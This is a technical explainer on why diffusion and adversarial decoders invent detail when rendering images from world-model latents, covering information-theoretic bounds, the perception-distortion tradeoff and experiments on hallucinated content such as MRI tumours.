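# Invented detail in images decoded from world-model latents by diffusion and adversarial decoders

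## How a world model's prediction becomes a picture, and what counts as invented

A world model is a neural network that has learned from recordings how an environment behaves. It predicts what comes next from what has happened so far and the actions an agent takes. Engineers use world models to train game-playing agents, to let robots plan and to evaluate robot control software. Many world models predict a compact set of numbers that represents the scene rather than an image, which takes far less computation than predicting video. People cannot read those numbers, so researchers add another network that turns them into pictures. The sharpest pictures come from networks like those behind modern image generators. These networks produce a complete image even when the numbers only partly describe the scene, and they fill the gaps with details typical of the images they learned from.

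### From camera frame to latent and back

A camera is mounted above a table with a red cup on it, and a robot arm is about to push the cup to the left. An *encoder* turns the camera frame into a *latent*, the compressed internal state in which the world model represents the scene. Suppose this latent records that there is a cup and where it stands, but not its colour. The *predictor* computes the next latent, in which the cup stands further left, from this one and the planned push. It then uses that output to compute the latent after that. A sequence of latents built this way is a *rollout*. Finally, a *decoder* turns each latent into an image. Every pixel must have a colour, so the decoder has to supply one for the cup.

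In the notation of *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), the encoder turns a frame x into a latent z = E(x), and the decoder turns a latent into an image x̂ = D(z). *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes the prediction step in between for a family of robot world models with up to 8 billion parameters. Its predictor g computes ẑ₂ = g(z₁, a₁), where a₁ is the first action, then ẑ₃ = g(z₁, ẑ₂, a₁, a₂), and so on. The hat marks a latent that was predicted rather than encoded from a real frame. The predictor also takes the robot's readings of its own posture, which these equations omit. To choose actions, RoboJEPA encodes a photograph of the goal and searches for the actions whose rollout ends closest to that latent. This doesn't require a decoder, which is there to let people see the predictions.

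### Why latents leave things out

The decoder has to invent detail partly because the latent is much smaller than the image. The world model behind *LePlanner* (2026) represents a scene with 192 numbers, from which the decoder has to produce a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, or 150,528 values. Some of the scene's detail is therefore lost. According to *Rethinking Video Autoencoders for Interactive World Models* (Ramanana Rahary, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a strongly compressed latent keeps a scene's layout and meaning but little of its texture.

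Training can also be designed to remove detail from the latent. Many recent latents come from joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn by predicting the latent of what comes next rather than its pixels. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) explains that such a latent keeps the information that helps to predict another latent and drops what is unpredictable. Yann LeCun, who proposed the design, explained the motivation in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* with the example of a driver, who has to anticipate the other cars but not the position of each leaf on roadside trees.

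*Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) provides a real counterpart to the colourless cup. It describes small world models trained on a triangle that moves and turns on a plain canvas. The training objective favoured latents that were easy to predict and from which another network could recover the action just taken. In one version, the actions controlled only the triangle's position, while its rotation was random. Orientation did not help to recover the action and could not be predicted, so storing it would only have raised the training error. A decoder trained on the frozen encoder's latents drew a blurred, roughly symmetric blob in the right place. When the actions also controlled rotation, the decoder drew a sharp triangle pointing the right way. The experiment is a toy, but it is well controlled, because the triangle moved in the same three ways in both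 versions and only the available actions differed.

Whether the loss matters depends on the task. Alonso, Jelley and colleagues argued in *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024) that it often does, because a distant pedestrian or a traffic light takes up few pixels but should still change what a driver does. Their system, DIAMOND, predicts the next frame of an Atari game directly in pixels, without a latent. They compared it with IRIS, an earlier world model that first converts each frame into a short string of discrete codes. In frames that IRIS generated for Asterix, an enemy turned into a reward, back into an enemy, and into a reward again. This did not happen in DIAMOND's frames. Agents trained inside DIAMOND scored about 3,700 points in Asterix, compared with about 850 for IRIS. Alonso and colleagues think the world model probably caused the difference, because the agents were similar.

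### Three kinds of decoder

A *regression decoder* is trained only to minimise pixel error. It produces one image per latent, and when several images would fit the latent, its output is close to their average, such as a cup in a muddy blend of all the cup colours in its training data. The blob in the triangle experiment is also an average of this kind.

An *adversarial decoder* is also trained against a second network, which learns to tell real images from generated ones. A muddy cup would be easy to identify as generated, so training pushes the decoder to produce a plausible colour. A *diffusion decoder* starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the latent. Because the noise differs between runs, the same latent can produce a red cup on one run and a blue cup on the next.

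The *decoder prior* is what a decoder has learned about typical images, and the decoder uses it wherever the latent leaves a choice open. *Invented detail* is content in a decoded image that the latent did not determine. If the latent leaves a cup's colour open, a muddy colour and a crisp blue both come from the prior. The muddy colour looks uncertain, so a viewer can discount it, but nothing about the crisp blue shows the viewer that it was invented.

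Researchers judge decoded images by two standards. *Distortion* is the measured difference between a decoded image and the true one, for example the mean squared error. *Realism* is how hard it is to tell decoded images, as a population, from real ones. The muddy cup has low distortion, since it is never very far from the truth, but poor realism. A cup decoded in a definite but wrong colour has good realism but high distortion.

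Decoders also differ in purpose. Researchers train a *post-hoc decoder* after freezing the world model, and use it only to inspect the latents. *H-JEPA* (2026) uses a small regression decoder, trained with mean squared error, "for visualization only". A *built-in decoder* is part of the world model and produces its official output. CADRE, a family of video compressors by Ramanana Rahary and colleagues, has built-in diffusion decoders, which generate the frames a person sees while steering the world model live.

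### Three failures that look alike on screen

Suppose a rollout ends with a picture of an unblemished blue cup at the edge of the table. After the real push, the actual cup is red, has a crack down one side and stands in the middle. The crack is missing from the picture because the encoder never recorded it. The position is wrong because the predictor moved the cup too far, and the decoder supplied the blue. The image looks clean and doesn't show which component caused each error.

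Comparing decoded pictures with the real frame can help locate the source of an error. *Mind the Gap* (2026), an analysis of planning with a small JEPA model, shows the real future frame beside two decoded pictures, one from the latent that the encoder computes for that frame and one from the latent that the predictor forecast. If a cup is in the right place in the first picture and the wrong place in the second, the error probably came from the predictor. If a crack in the real frame is missing from both, either the encoder failed to store it or the decoder failed to draw it, and the comparison doesn't show which. If the decoder samples, a difference in colour between the two pictures may also be due to chance.

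Cheung and He (2026) quantify the same comparison in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*. Their decoder outputs positions and angles instead of an image, so they can measure its errors against the simulator's true state. They apply it to the latent of the real next frame and to the predicted latent, and the gap between the two errors is the predictor's contribution. In TwoRoom, a simple navigation task, the predictor accounted for essentially all of the error. In OGBench-Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, it accounted for 0.3%. Cheung and He take this small share as a warning that the method has little power in OGBench-Cube, not as evidence that the predictor is accurate, because the error from encoding and reading out the scene is much larger than any error the predictor adds.

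Encoder errors and decoder errors are harder to tell apart. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, sort failures by the stage that causes them, but even they group encoder and decoder failures together as "perceptual hallucination". Testing the decoder on real frames first partly solves this problem. The decoder that *LePlanner* uses for the TwoRooms task reproduces unseen frames almost perfectly, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 54.8 decibels, so an oddity in a decoded rollout probably comes from the world model. For PushT, a task in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block, the decoder is accurate enough to locate the disc and block, but too rough for blur to count as evidence about the world model.

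### Faithfulness and truth

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the latent determined what an image shows. An image can be faithful without being accurate about the world, or the reverse.

The picture of the misplaced cup is faithful to a false prediction, because the predicted latent had the cup at the edge and the decoder drew it there. Hansen and Wang describe a more complicated case. When a world model receives a maze unlike any in its training data, the reconstruction might show the agent and the goal in the right places but inside the walls of a maze from training. They attribute this to the encoder and decoder together, which map unfamiliar structure onto the closest familiar example. If the wrong walls are already in the latent, the picture faithfully shows a false state, and the predictor will simulate movement around walls that do not exist. If only the decoder added them, the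 picture misrepresents the latent that the predictor uses.

A decoder can invent a detail that happens to be correct. For example, if most cups in its training data were red, it might draw a red cup even though the latent contains no information about the cup's colour. If the real cup is red, the picture is accurate, but the decoder would still draw a red cup if the real one were replaced with a blue one. Anyone who concluded from matching decoded and real frames that the world model keeps track of colour would be wrong, and testing more red cups would not reveal the error.

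*Valdi* (2026) trains each post-hoc decoder on data collected by the same model whose latents it will decode, so that, according to the paper, "the decoded futures faithfully reflect that model's predictions". This helps because a decoder can misread latents unlike those it was trained on. But it doesn't show what the decoder adds where the latents are incomplete, so matching the decoder to the model is not enough to support a claim of faithfulness.

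### Invented texture, objects and motion

Texture, such as the grain of the table or the glaze on the cup, is usually the mildest kind of invention, but it can still make up most of a picture. Alonso and colleagues also trained a version of DIAMOND on the shooting game Counter-Strike: Global Offensive. This version predicts frames of 56 by 30 pixels to save computation, and a second diffusion model enlarges them to 280 by 150, so the final image has 25 pixels for every predicted pixel.

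An invented object changes what a viewer believes is in the scene. For example, a decoder trained on kitchen videos might add a saucer under the cup. The Counter-Strike model can produce similar inventions, although it has no separate latent. It uses only a few past frames, so when the player walks up to a wall or loses sight of the surroundings, the model may lose the current state and generate a new weapon or a new area of the map.

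A decoder can invent motion when one latent represents several frames of video. Ramanana Rahary and colleagues note that in CADRE's compressors of this kind, the decoder has learned the order of those frames from real video. If the latent recorded only that the arm had touched the cup and where the cup ended up, the decoder would have to fill in whether the cup slid or wobbled on the way.

The number of pixels an error covers is a poor measure of how much it matters. The Asterix enemy that turned into a reward was tiny, but an agent trained on those frames was learning to run towards enemies that kill it.

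### When the decoder is part of the model

For a post-hoc decoder, "invented" clearly means detail that the decoder adds to the world model's prediction. The decoder in *LePlanner* is outside the control loop, so a colour it adds to a cup is not part of what the world model predicted.

When the decoder is built in, one can reasonably object that the picture is the prediction, so it makes little sense to say that one component invented part of it. The official output of a world model that runs on CADRE is video. If the latent leaves a cup's colour open, showing a red cup on one run and a blue one on the next is a valid way to express uncertainty about the colour. Some predictors do the same thing a stage earlier, when they sample one future out of many.

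I̶t̶ matters here whether the rest of the model ever receives the picture.

In CADRE-based models, the predictor computes the next latent from earlier latents and actions, so if the decoder makes a cup blue, the color has no effect on what happens later in the rollout, even if the decoder keeps the cup blue from frame to frame. DIAMOND instead feeds each generated frame back in as input for the next one, so a weapon that appears from nowhere becomes part of the simulated world. That weapon should not be called a decoding error, because the model predicts later frames from it.

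Some systems fall in between. *PearlVLA* (2026), a robot control model that refines its plans in latent space, has a separately trained renderer that turns predicted features into images. The robot does not use the renderer while operating, so the renderer resembles a post-hoc decoder. But its images are used to compute the reward during training, so a detail it invents could still influence what the robot learns to do.

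## Why a sharp picture of an incomplete latent must contain guesses

When the latent doesn't specify a detail, the decoder can fill it in only from its prior and, if it is a diffusion decoder, random noise. Neither depends on the particular scene in front of the camera, so any detail they add about that scene is a guess. Information theory and the theory of image restoration make this argument precise and quantify the error that guessing adds.

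### The latent sets a ceiling

Let x be the true image, z the latent and x̂ the decoded image. They form a chain, x → z → x̂, in which the decoded image has no connection with the true one except through the latent. Every such chain obeys the *data-processing inequality*, a textbook result:

I(x; x̂) ≤ I(x; z)

I stands for *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The decoded image therefore cannot carry more information about the true image than the latent does. A larger decoder or longer training can raise the left side toward the right side, but not above it.

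The chain also applies to rollouts, where x is the real future frame and z is the predicted latent. z then lacks both what the encoder dropped and whatever the past did not determine, such as a nudge from a passer-by. If the decoder also receives earlier frames directly, those frames count as part of z.

A decoder can draw fine detail that the latent doesn't contain. For example, it can draw a sharp hairline crack in a cup when the latent holds no trace of the real crack, but the drawn crack then gives no information about where the real one is.

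### Three ways to colour the cup

Suppose that, given the latent, a cup is red with probability 0.7 and blue otherwise, with blue coded as 0 and red as 1. A regression decoder is trained to output the single value c that minimizes the expected squared error, 0.7(1 − c)² + 0.3c². The minimum is 0.21, at c = 0.7, which is a mixture of 70% red and 30% blue. The same reasoning applies to every pixel, so the best image by squared error is the *conditional mean*, the average of all images that fit the latent, weighted by their probability. If a crack could be in either of two places, the average contains a faint smear in both.

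A decoder could avoid the mixture by always drawing the most likely colour. Every cup is then a crisp red. Each wrong colour has a squared error of 1, and 30% of the real cups are blue, so the mean squared error is 0.30. But a thousand of these pictures would include no blue cups, so they wouldn't match the real population. To match it, the decoder has to sample, drawing red 70% of the time and blue 30%. It then draws blue for a red cup 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3) and red for a blue cup another 21% (0.3 × 0.7), which raises the mean squared error to 0.42.

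Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, relate realism to how often an ideal observer can correctly tell whether an image is real or decoded. The observer's success rate is one half plus half the *total-variation distance* between the populations of real and decoded images, which runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. For the cup, this gives the last column below.

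| What the decoder draws | Mean squared error | How often a definite colour is wrong | Ideal observer's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average, a red-blue mixture | 0.21 | Never definite | 100% |
| Always the likeliest colour, red | 0.30 | 30% | 65% |
| A sample, red or blue | 0.42 | 42% | 50%, a coin toss |

The sampler's error is exactly twice that of the mixture, and this is true for any image and any latent. Given the latent, the true image and an exact sample are two independent draws from the same distribution, the *posterior*. Each differs from the conditional mean by the minimum error, D_min, on average, and independent differences add up:

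E‖x − x̂‖² = E‖x − x̄‖² + E‖x̄ − x̂‖² = 2 D_min

where x̄ is the conditional mean. In the decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio, a doubled error is a loss of about 3 dB.

### The perception-distortion tradeoff

Blau and Michaeli proved that the conflict extends well beyond squared error. As the limit on a decoder's average distortion is lowered, the best realism it can achieve stays the same or gets worse. For most common ways of comparing populations, the tradeoff curve is also convex, so the tradeoff is most severe at the two ends. For example, a decoder that is already very realistic has to accept a large increase in distortion to become slightly more realistic.

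The proof works for any measure of distortion, including those that compare images by the features a neural network extracts from them. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) therefore treats the theorem as a strong counterargument to researchers' hope that a measure closer to human perception would solve the problem. According to the paper, minimising any distortion will produce artefacts for some data unless the compressed code allows perfect reconstruction. The severity of the conflict still depends on the measure, and Blau and Michaeli found it milder for measures that capture similarity of meaning.

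One of their experiments added noise to images built from a hundred small tiles, most of them handwritten digits and about one in eleven blank. The conditional mean gave blurry digits. Always picking the most likely reconstruction gave sharp tiles, but more of them came out blank as the noise increased. The equivalent in a decoded rollout would be a sharp picture of an empty table where there might have been a cup.

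They also compared 16 methods for enlarging photographs fourfold. None combined the lowest distortion with the best realism, and the most realistic methods had nearly √2 times the root-mean-square error of the most accurate ones, or close to double the squared error. The proof matters more than this comparison, because testing 16 methods can't rule out a better one. Among methods far from the limit, realism and accuracy often improved together, so a better decoder or world model can improve both. Benchmarks are needed to test whether this happens in real rollouts.

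### When realism costs less than double

Exact sampling doubles the error, but it is not always the cheapest way to be realistic. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, derived the exact curve for squared error. They measure the gap P between the real and decoded populations by the Wasserstein-2 distance, roughly the root-mean-square distance by which one would have to move the images of one population to turn it into the other. The smallest possible error is then

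D(P) = D_min + (P* − P)²

for any P up to P*, the gap that the conditional mean leaves. Perfect realism costs an extra (P*)², which is at most D_min and often less.

A decoder can match the real population with less error than a sampler, as a variant of the cup example shows. Suppose that half of all cups are red and half are blue, and that the latent holds a weak clue to the colour. For half of the latents the odds are 70 to 30 in favour of red, and for the other half they are 70 to 30 in favour of blue. The conditional mean still has an error of 0.21 and a sampler still has 0.42. A decoder that always draws the likelier colour has an error of only 0.30, and it produces equal numbers of red and blue cups, as in the real population.

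This deterministic decoder hides uncertainty from anyone inspecting a world model. It returns the same red cup every time it decodes a given latent, although the real cup is blue in 30% of such cases. Repeated runs of the sampler would reveal this uncertainty, but each single picture from it is less informative. The latent carries about 0.12 bits of information about the cup's colour. A picture in the more likely colour preserves all of it, while a single sampled picture preserves about 0.02 bits.

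According to Freirich and colleagues, sampling from the posterior is the best strategy for perfect realism if the available information determines some components of the image exactly and reveals nothing about the others. They consider this unlikely in most practical settings. The original cup example meets this condition if 70% of all cups are red and the latent records the cup's position exactly but nothing about its colour. Latents designed to drop unpredictable detail might come closer to this case than the blurred photographs used in image restoration, but this is a conjecture.

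*Flow Map Denoisers* (2026), a paper on image restoration, restates the finding that the whole curve comes from blending two outputs, the conditional mean and the best perfectly realistic image. For the original cup, an even blend has an error of about 0.26, so giving up half of the realism removes three quarters of the extra error that full realism adds. Averaging several samples from one latent has a similar effect, because with n samples the error falls to (1 + 1/n) times the minimum. *Training-Free Rate-Distortion-Perception Traversal With Diffusion* (2026) describes an earlier restoration method that can use such averages to set the balance between error and realism.

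### How the size of the latent enters

In image restoration, the damage to the image is given, whereas a latent is closer to a compressed file, whose designer decides what to store. *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (Blau and Michaeli, 2019) extended the tradeoff to this case by adding the *rate*, the number of bits in the code. Its rate-distortion-perception function gives the lowest rate at which a system could keep both the distortion and the gap in realism within set limits. Requiring more realism generally means using more bits or accepting more distortion. When distortion is measured as squared error, perfect realism requires at most twice the lowest distortion possible at the same rate without a realism requirement.

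They solved the case of a source with two values, as in the cup example. If the code contains no bits and the output must look perfectly realistic, the chance of error is 2pq, where p and q are the probabilities of the two values. With 0.7 and 0.3, this is the same 0.42. The conflict is strongest at low rates and vanishes when the code is good enough for perfect reconstruction.

Requiring perfect realism adds error, but the added error shrinks quickly as more bits are stored, according to a formula for bell-shaped (Gaussian) data in Chen and Khisti (2026), *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*. Perfect realism doubles the error when no bits are stored, adds about 47% at a tenth of a bit per number, and adds only about 7% at one bit per number. This suggests that realism adds substantial error mainly in the parts of a scene about which the latent holds almost nothing.

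These small increases in error depend on a lenient standard of realism, which only requires each decoded number to follow the right distribution on its own. A stricter standard requires the whole sequence to be jointly realistic. Chen and Khisti report that perfect realism by this standard requires exactly twice the minimum squared error at every rate, provided that the encoder and decoder share no random numbers. An ordinary encoder achieves this if the decoder samples from the posterior. The stricter standard seems closer to what people expect of a picture, since a cup made of individually plausible pixels may not look like a cup. But the theorem assumes an optimal code for a long series of independent samples, so it describes an ideal rather than any particular world model.

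*Conditional Perceptual Quality Preserving Image Compression* (2023) considers a setup similar to post-hoc decoding, in which an encoder and decoder are first trained for squared error and a second, realistic decoder is then trained for the same code. Training in this order also at most doubles the error. However, a world-model encoder has usually not learned to minimise pixel error, so D_min may already be large, and the realistic decoder's error can be up to twice that.

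The encoder would also store different information if realism were the goal from the start. Chen and Khisti explain that, for Gaussian data with many components, an optimal encoder for low distortion skips the faintest components, which often correspond to fine texture. When a realism constraint is active, the optimal encoder gives every component some bits. A decoder added afterward cannot change the allocation, so it has to invent the texture that such an encoder would have stored.

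A video decoder can aim to make each frame realistic on its own or to make the frames realistic as a sequence. The second aim gives steadier video, but it also leads to what Chen and Khisti call error permanence, in which reconstruction errors carry over into later frames. If a decoder has guessed that a cup is blue, it has to keep the cup blue for the sequence to be realistic, because real cups do not change colour. A colour that stays constant through a decoded rollout is therefore not evidence that the latents contain it.

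### Uncertainty at least doubles as well

Squared error measures how far a picture is from the truth. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, asked instead how widely the errors spread, and derived a tradeoff between this spread and realism. They use the same chain as above, with a degraded image in the place of the latent. Their measure of spread is *entropy power*,

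N = (1/2πe) · e^(2h/d)

where h is the differential entropy, a measure of how spread out a continuous quantity is, and d is the number of dimensions. For a single Gaussian number, the entropy power equals the variance.

The *inherent uncertainty* of a problem is the entropy power of the true image given the observation, written N(x|z) here. It reflects what the observation lost and is the same for every decoder. The *uncertainty-perception function* U(P) is the smallest entropy power of the error x̂ − x that any decoder can achieve while keeping its gap in realism below P. Cohen and colleagues define this gap separately for each observation, so the images decoded from one latent must be distributed like the true images that have that latent, even if the decoded images as a whole already resemble real ones. The deterministic red-or-blue decoder above would fail this test.

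At perfect realism, U is at least twice the inherent uncertainty, and exactly twice for Gaussian data. The reason is similar to that for squared error. The decoded image must be an independent draw from the posterior, and the entropy power of a sum or difference of two independent quantities is at least the sum of their entropy powers. Here the two entropy powers are equal, which gives the factor of two.

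Their Gaussian example lends itself to numbers. The true value x has variance 1, and the observation is x plus noise of variance σ². The inherent uncertainty is then σ²/(1 + σ²), or 0.5 if σ² = 1. The decoder outputs the conditional mean plus random noise of its own, and the more noise it adds, up to the posterior's own spread, the more realistic its outputs become. The smallest possible uncertainty is

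U(P) = N(x|z) · [1 + (P + 1 − √((P + 1)² − 1))²]

where P is a symmetric version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much two distributions differ. At P = 0, perfect realism, the result is 1.0, twice the inherent uncertainty. At P = 0.25 it is 0.625, and at P = 1 it is about 0.54. Most of the added uncertainty comes with the last step towards perfect realism.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff becomes steeper for images, which have many dimensions. Their general lower bound is the inherent uncertainty multiplied by a factor η(P) between 1 and 2. With realism measured by a particular Rényi divergence, a gap of P = 1 gives a factor of about 1.11 in two dimensions but 1.99 in the 150,528 dimensions of a 224 by 224 colour image. Part of this steepness comes from how realism is measured. Divergence adds up over independent pixels, so a total gap of 1 is a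 far stricter requirement for a whole image than for two numbers.

Entropy power is also a poor measure when a cup's colour could only be one of two exact shades. Its entropy power would then be zero, so a lower bound of twice that value would also be zero and rule nothing out. The same happens with Gaussian data if the latent fixes even one direction of the image exactly, because entropy power multiplies the spreads in all directions together. The doubling of squared error has neither problem. Cohen and colleagues' theorem is therefore most informative about images that are uncertain in all their pixels, and less informative about a choice between two distinct objects.

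### Super-resolution and inpainting experiments

To test the theory, Cohen and colleagues first compared methods for restoring photographs from the BSD100 benchmark after a fourfold reduction in size, including networks trained for low pixel error, adversarial networks and latent diffusion models. They used three automatic quality scores, HyperIQA, LIQE and Q-Align, as proxies for realism. No method combined low uncertainty with high quality. Among the methods closest to that combination, modest gains in quality came with large increases in uncertainty. Distortion also increased with uncertainty.

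In the second experiment, latent diffusion models filled in missing parts of images from the SeeTrue dataset. The trends were similar, and in the examples Cohen and colleagues show, the more realistic outputs contain more hallucinated content.

These experiments support the theory less directly than their agreement with it might suggest. The quality scores measure how good an image looks, whereas the theorem concerns the distribution of images for each observation. Uncertainty was too hard to measure in full-size images, so Cohen and colleagues used an upper bound computed from the covariance of the errors. Mean squared error depends largely on the same covariance, so its strong link with the bound partly follows from how the bound is computed. However, they found similar trends when they repeated the super-resolution analysis with direct estimates of uncertainty on patches of 9 by 9 pixels.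 The experiments did not include world-model latents.

*Training-Free Rate-Distortion-Perception Traversal With Diffusion* points out that results for realism given each observation do not carry over directly to realism over the whole population, nor do results for restoration carry over directly to compression. For the cup with a weak clue, the lowest-error decoder is perfectly realistic over the whole population but not given each observation.

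### A limit for single pictures

All of these results concern averages. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) derives an error bound that needs no probabilities. For a given measurement, the *feasible set* contains all realistic images that could have produced it, up to a known level of noise. The diameter of the set is the distance between its two most different members. Whatever image a decoder outputs, at least one member is at least half the diameter away from it, so the decoder could be wrong by that much without the error being detectable from the measurement.

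A decoder is consistent if its output, measured again, agrees with the original measurement to within the noise. If a consistent decoder also produces realistic images and gives nearly the same image each time, it must hallucinate details of sizes up to half the diameter for at least one possible true image. A consistent and realistic decoder cannot add a false detail larger than the full diameter. The first result does not apply to a diffusion decoder whose samples range over the whole feasible set, but each picture it shows is still at least half a diameter from some candidate. Agreement with the measurement does not rule out this error, because all the candidates agree with the measurement by construction.

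In a small experiment, Iagaru and colleagues trained the same network three times to restore reduced images of handwritten digits, with noise levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and inspected the first 100 test images by eye. Without noise, no two images in the dataset had exactly the same reduced version, and the network produced no hallucinations, even though three of the ten digits were missing from its training data. With noise, different digits could produce the same noisy reduced image, and hallucinations appeared, more of them at the higher level. Counting by eye leaves room for judgement, and the researchers describe some cases as ambiguous. Still, because the architecture stayed the same, the result fits the claim that lost information causes false details.

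### Finding the guesses and measuring the gap

A viewer can't tell from a bound on error whether to doubt the cup's colour or its handle. *CHEM* (2025), a paper on hallucinations in image processing, stresses that many applications require locating the risky regions of an image as well as knowing that a model is prone to hallucinate. Repeated sampling can partly locate these regions. *FixAnything* (2026) uses a generative video model to clean up views of three-dimensional scenes reconstructed from a few photographs. Its preliminary test ran the model five times with different random seeds and measured how much each pixel varied. On scenes from the DL3DV dataset, the quarter of pixels that varied least had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 25.7 dB, compared with 14.4 dB for the quarter that varied most. Squared error was therefore roughly thirteen times higher in the most variable quarter.

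That makes variation a useful warning sign, but consistency is weaker evidence that a detail is real, as the cup that is always red shows. Iagaru and colleagues also warn that uncertainty estimates from generative models can be miscalibrated and make a hallucination look certain. They propose checking individual details instead. A user adds a detail to the picture or removes one, keeping only the part of the change that the measurement would not register. If the edited picture still looks realistic and differs in meaning from the decoder's outputs, the measurement cannot show whether the detail was there. The method requires a linear measurement, and a neural encoder is not linear.

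The theorems also don't establish how much a particular world-model latent leaves out. They take D_min, the inherent uncertainty or the feasible set as given, and each has to come from data. A well-trained regression decoder gives only an upper estimate of D_min, because any weakness in the decoder adds errors on information that the latent does contain. Iagaru and colleagues' second method searches a dataset for very different images with compatible measurements and does not need linearity. For a world model, this would mean encoding many frames and looking for different frames with nearly identical latents, such as two frames that differ in the colour of a cup. Such a pair would show that the latent does not reliably separate the two colours. Finding none would prove little, because a finite dataset can only underestimate the feasible set's diameter, and the search rarely found matching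 images in their MRI data.

The ceiling of twice the minimum error assumes that the decoder samples from the true posterior for the latents it receives. Real diffusion decoders only approximate this posterior, and guidance or a small number of denoising steps can make the approximation worse. In a rollout, the decoder receives predicted latents, and even an ideal decoder trained on latents of real frames would sample images that fit them without allowing for the predictor's mistakes. It would draw a misplaced cup as sharply as a correctly placed one, and the error could be far more than double the minimum.

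## How adversarial and diffusion decoders fill the gaps

Adversarial and diffusion decoders both learn from their training images how to fill in details that the latent doesn't specify, though they learn this in different ways. The details they add to one scene therefore depend on which other scenes their developers collected.

### Why a wrong detail beats a blur

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, built an early adversarial decoder to see what a neural network retains about a picture. They took AlexNet, an image classifier, and trained decoders to turn the numbers in its upper layers back into photographs. Their loss has three weighted parts:

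L = λ_feat L_feat + λ_adv L_adv + λ_img L_img

L_img is the squared pixel error. L_feat is the squared difference between the features that a separate network, the comparator, extracts from the decoded image and from the original. L_adv is −log D(x̂), where D(x̂) is the *discriminator*'s estimate of the probability that the decoded image is real. The discriminator is the network that an adversarial decoder trains against.

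The adversarial part of the loss penalises averaged pictures. For the cup that is red with probability 0.7 and blue otherwise, the averaged picture is a muddy mixture of the two colours. No real cup looks like that, so suppose the discriminator gives it a 1% chance of being real. The adversarial loss is then −log 0.01, or 4.6. If the decoder always draws red instead, and the discriminator sees equally many real and decoded cups, 7 of every 17 red cups are real. The discriminator's best estimate that a red cup is real is therefore 41%, for a loss of 0.89. Adding the pixel errors worked out earlier, 0.21 for the mixture and 0.30 for red, gives totals of 0.21 + 4.6λ and 0.30 + 0.89λ, where λ is the adversarial weight. With only these two parts of the loss, always drawing red gives the lower total for any λ above about 0.024, even though it is wrong for 30% of cups.

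The discriminator usually doesn't receive the original alongside the decoded image, so it can't penalise the decoder for turning a red cup blue. When Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted AlexNet, they gave their discriminator the network's features as well as the image. A discriminator like this can penalise the colour change only if the features encode the cup's colour.

They then removed parts of the loss to see what each contributed. With pixel error alone, the images were too smooth. Adding the adversarial part made them sharp, but they showed objects that were not in the originals, because any natural-looking image that roughly fitted the blurry prediction satisfied the loss. The feature part was needed to make the decoder reproduce the original objects, but it preserves only the details that the comparator responds to. In a related experiment, autoencoders trained with a comparator that had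 learned to ignore colour changes produced images that did not keep the exact colour.

Four years later, Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, introduced VQGAN, an autoencoder that compresses images into discrete codes for an image generator. Its discriminator judges patches of the image, which gives it a good view of local texture but little basis for judging whether the cup belongs on the table. The weight of the adversarial loss changes during training:

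λ = ‖∇L_rec‖ / (‖∇L_GAN‖ + δ)

Each ∇ is the gradient of a loss with respect to the decoder's last layer, L_rec is the reconstruction loss, L_GAN is the adversarial loss, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The formula makes the adversarial gradient about as large as the reconstruction gradient, whatever the raw sizes of the losses. *HARP* (2022) used this recipe for a model that predicts video in latent space, and *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) used the adaptive weight to train decoders for frozen image encoders.

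### The same invention every time

These decoders have no random input. They compute x̂ = G(z), so they produce the same picture each time they decode a given latent, like the deterministic decoder in the earlier cup example. The resampling test looks for differences between repeated decodings, so it cannot reveal an invented colour.

Adding a noise input doesn't by itself make a decoder's output vary. Dosovitskiy and Brox pointed out that nothing in their loss would make the decoder use the noise. The training data contain only one image for each feature vector, so the decoder gets no examples of different images that fit the same vector.

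A deterministic decoder could also produce misleading patterns across latents. Suppose the latent records the cup's position but not its colour, and the discriminator penalises a decoder that never draws blue cups. The decoder can avoid the penalty only by tying colour to something the latent does record, such as by drawing cups blue near the left edge. A cup pushed to the left would then change colour partway through the rollout, and a viewer could mistake this for a prediction. This possibility follows from the decoder's structure, but how often it happens has to be measured.

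### Adding and removing tumours

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) ran a controlled test of how training images shape what a network invents. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, they trained networks to translate Flair MRI brain scans into T1-weighted ones. They used 1,700 synthetic slices, half healthy and half with tumours, and kept 300 for testing. They varied the share of tumour slices among the T1 training images across 11 levels, from 0% to 100%, and trained one network with each of three losses at each level, making 33 networks in all.

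One loss came from CycleGAN, an adversarial method that doesn't need matching pairs of scans. It trains a second network to translate the result back and penalises any difference from the original scan. Half of its Flair training scans always contained tumours, whatever the share on the T1 side. The other two losses used matched pairs, so the share of scans with tumours changed on both sides together. One was a conditional adversarial loss, whose discriminator receives the Flair scan along with the translation. The other was L1, the mean absolute pixel error, which has no adversarial part.

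Cohen, Luck and Honari checked the translations with a classifier that detected tumours with 80% accuracy, and measured the pixel error against the true T1 scans. With CycleGAN, more test scans were classified as having tumours as the share of training images with tumours rose. At 0% the network removed tumours from scans that had them, and at 100% it added tumours to healthy brains. Classifications were steadier with the conditional adversarial networks, but their pixel error changed with the training mix, and in the example images a tumour appeared and grew as the share rose. The L1 model was the most consistent. It clearly failed at 0%, when it had to translate tumours without having seen any in training. At 100% it could still translate healthy scans, probably because slices with tumours also contain healthy tissue.

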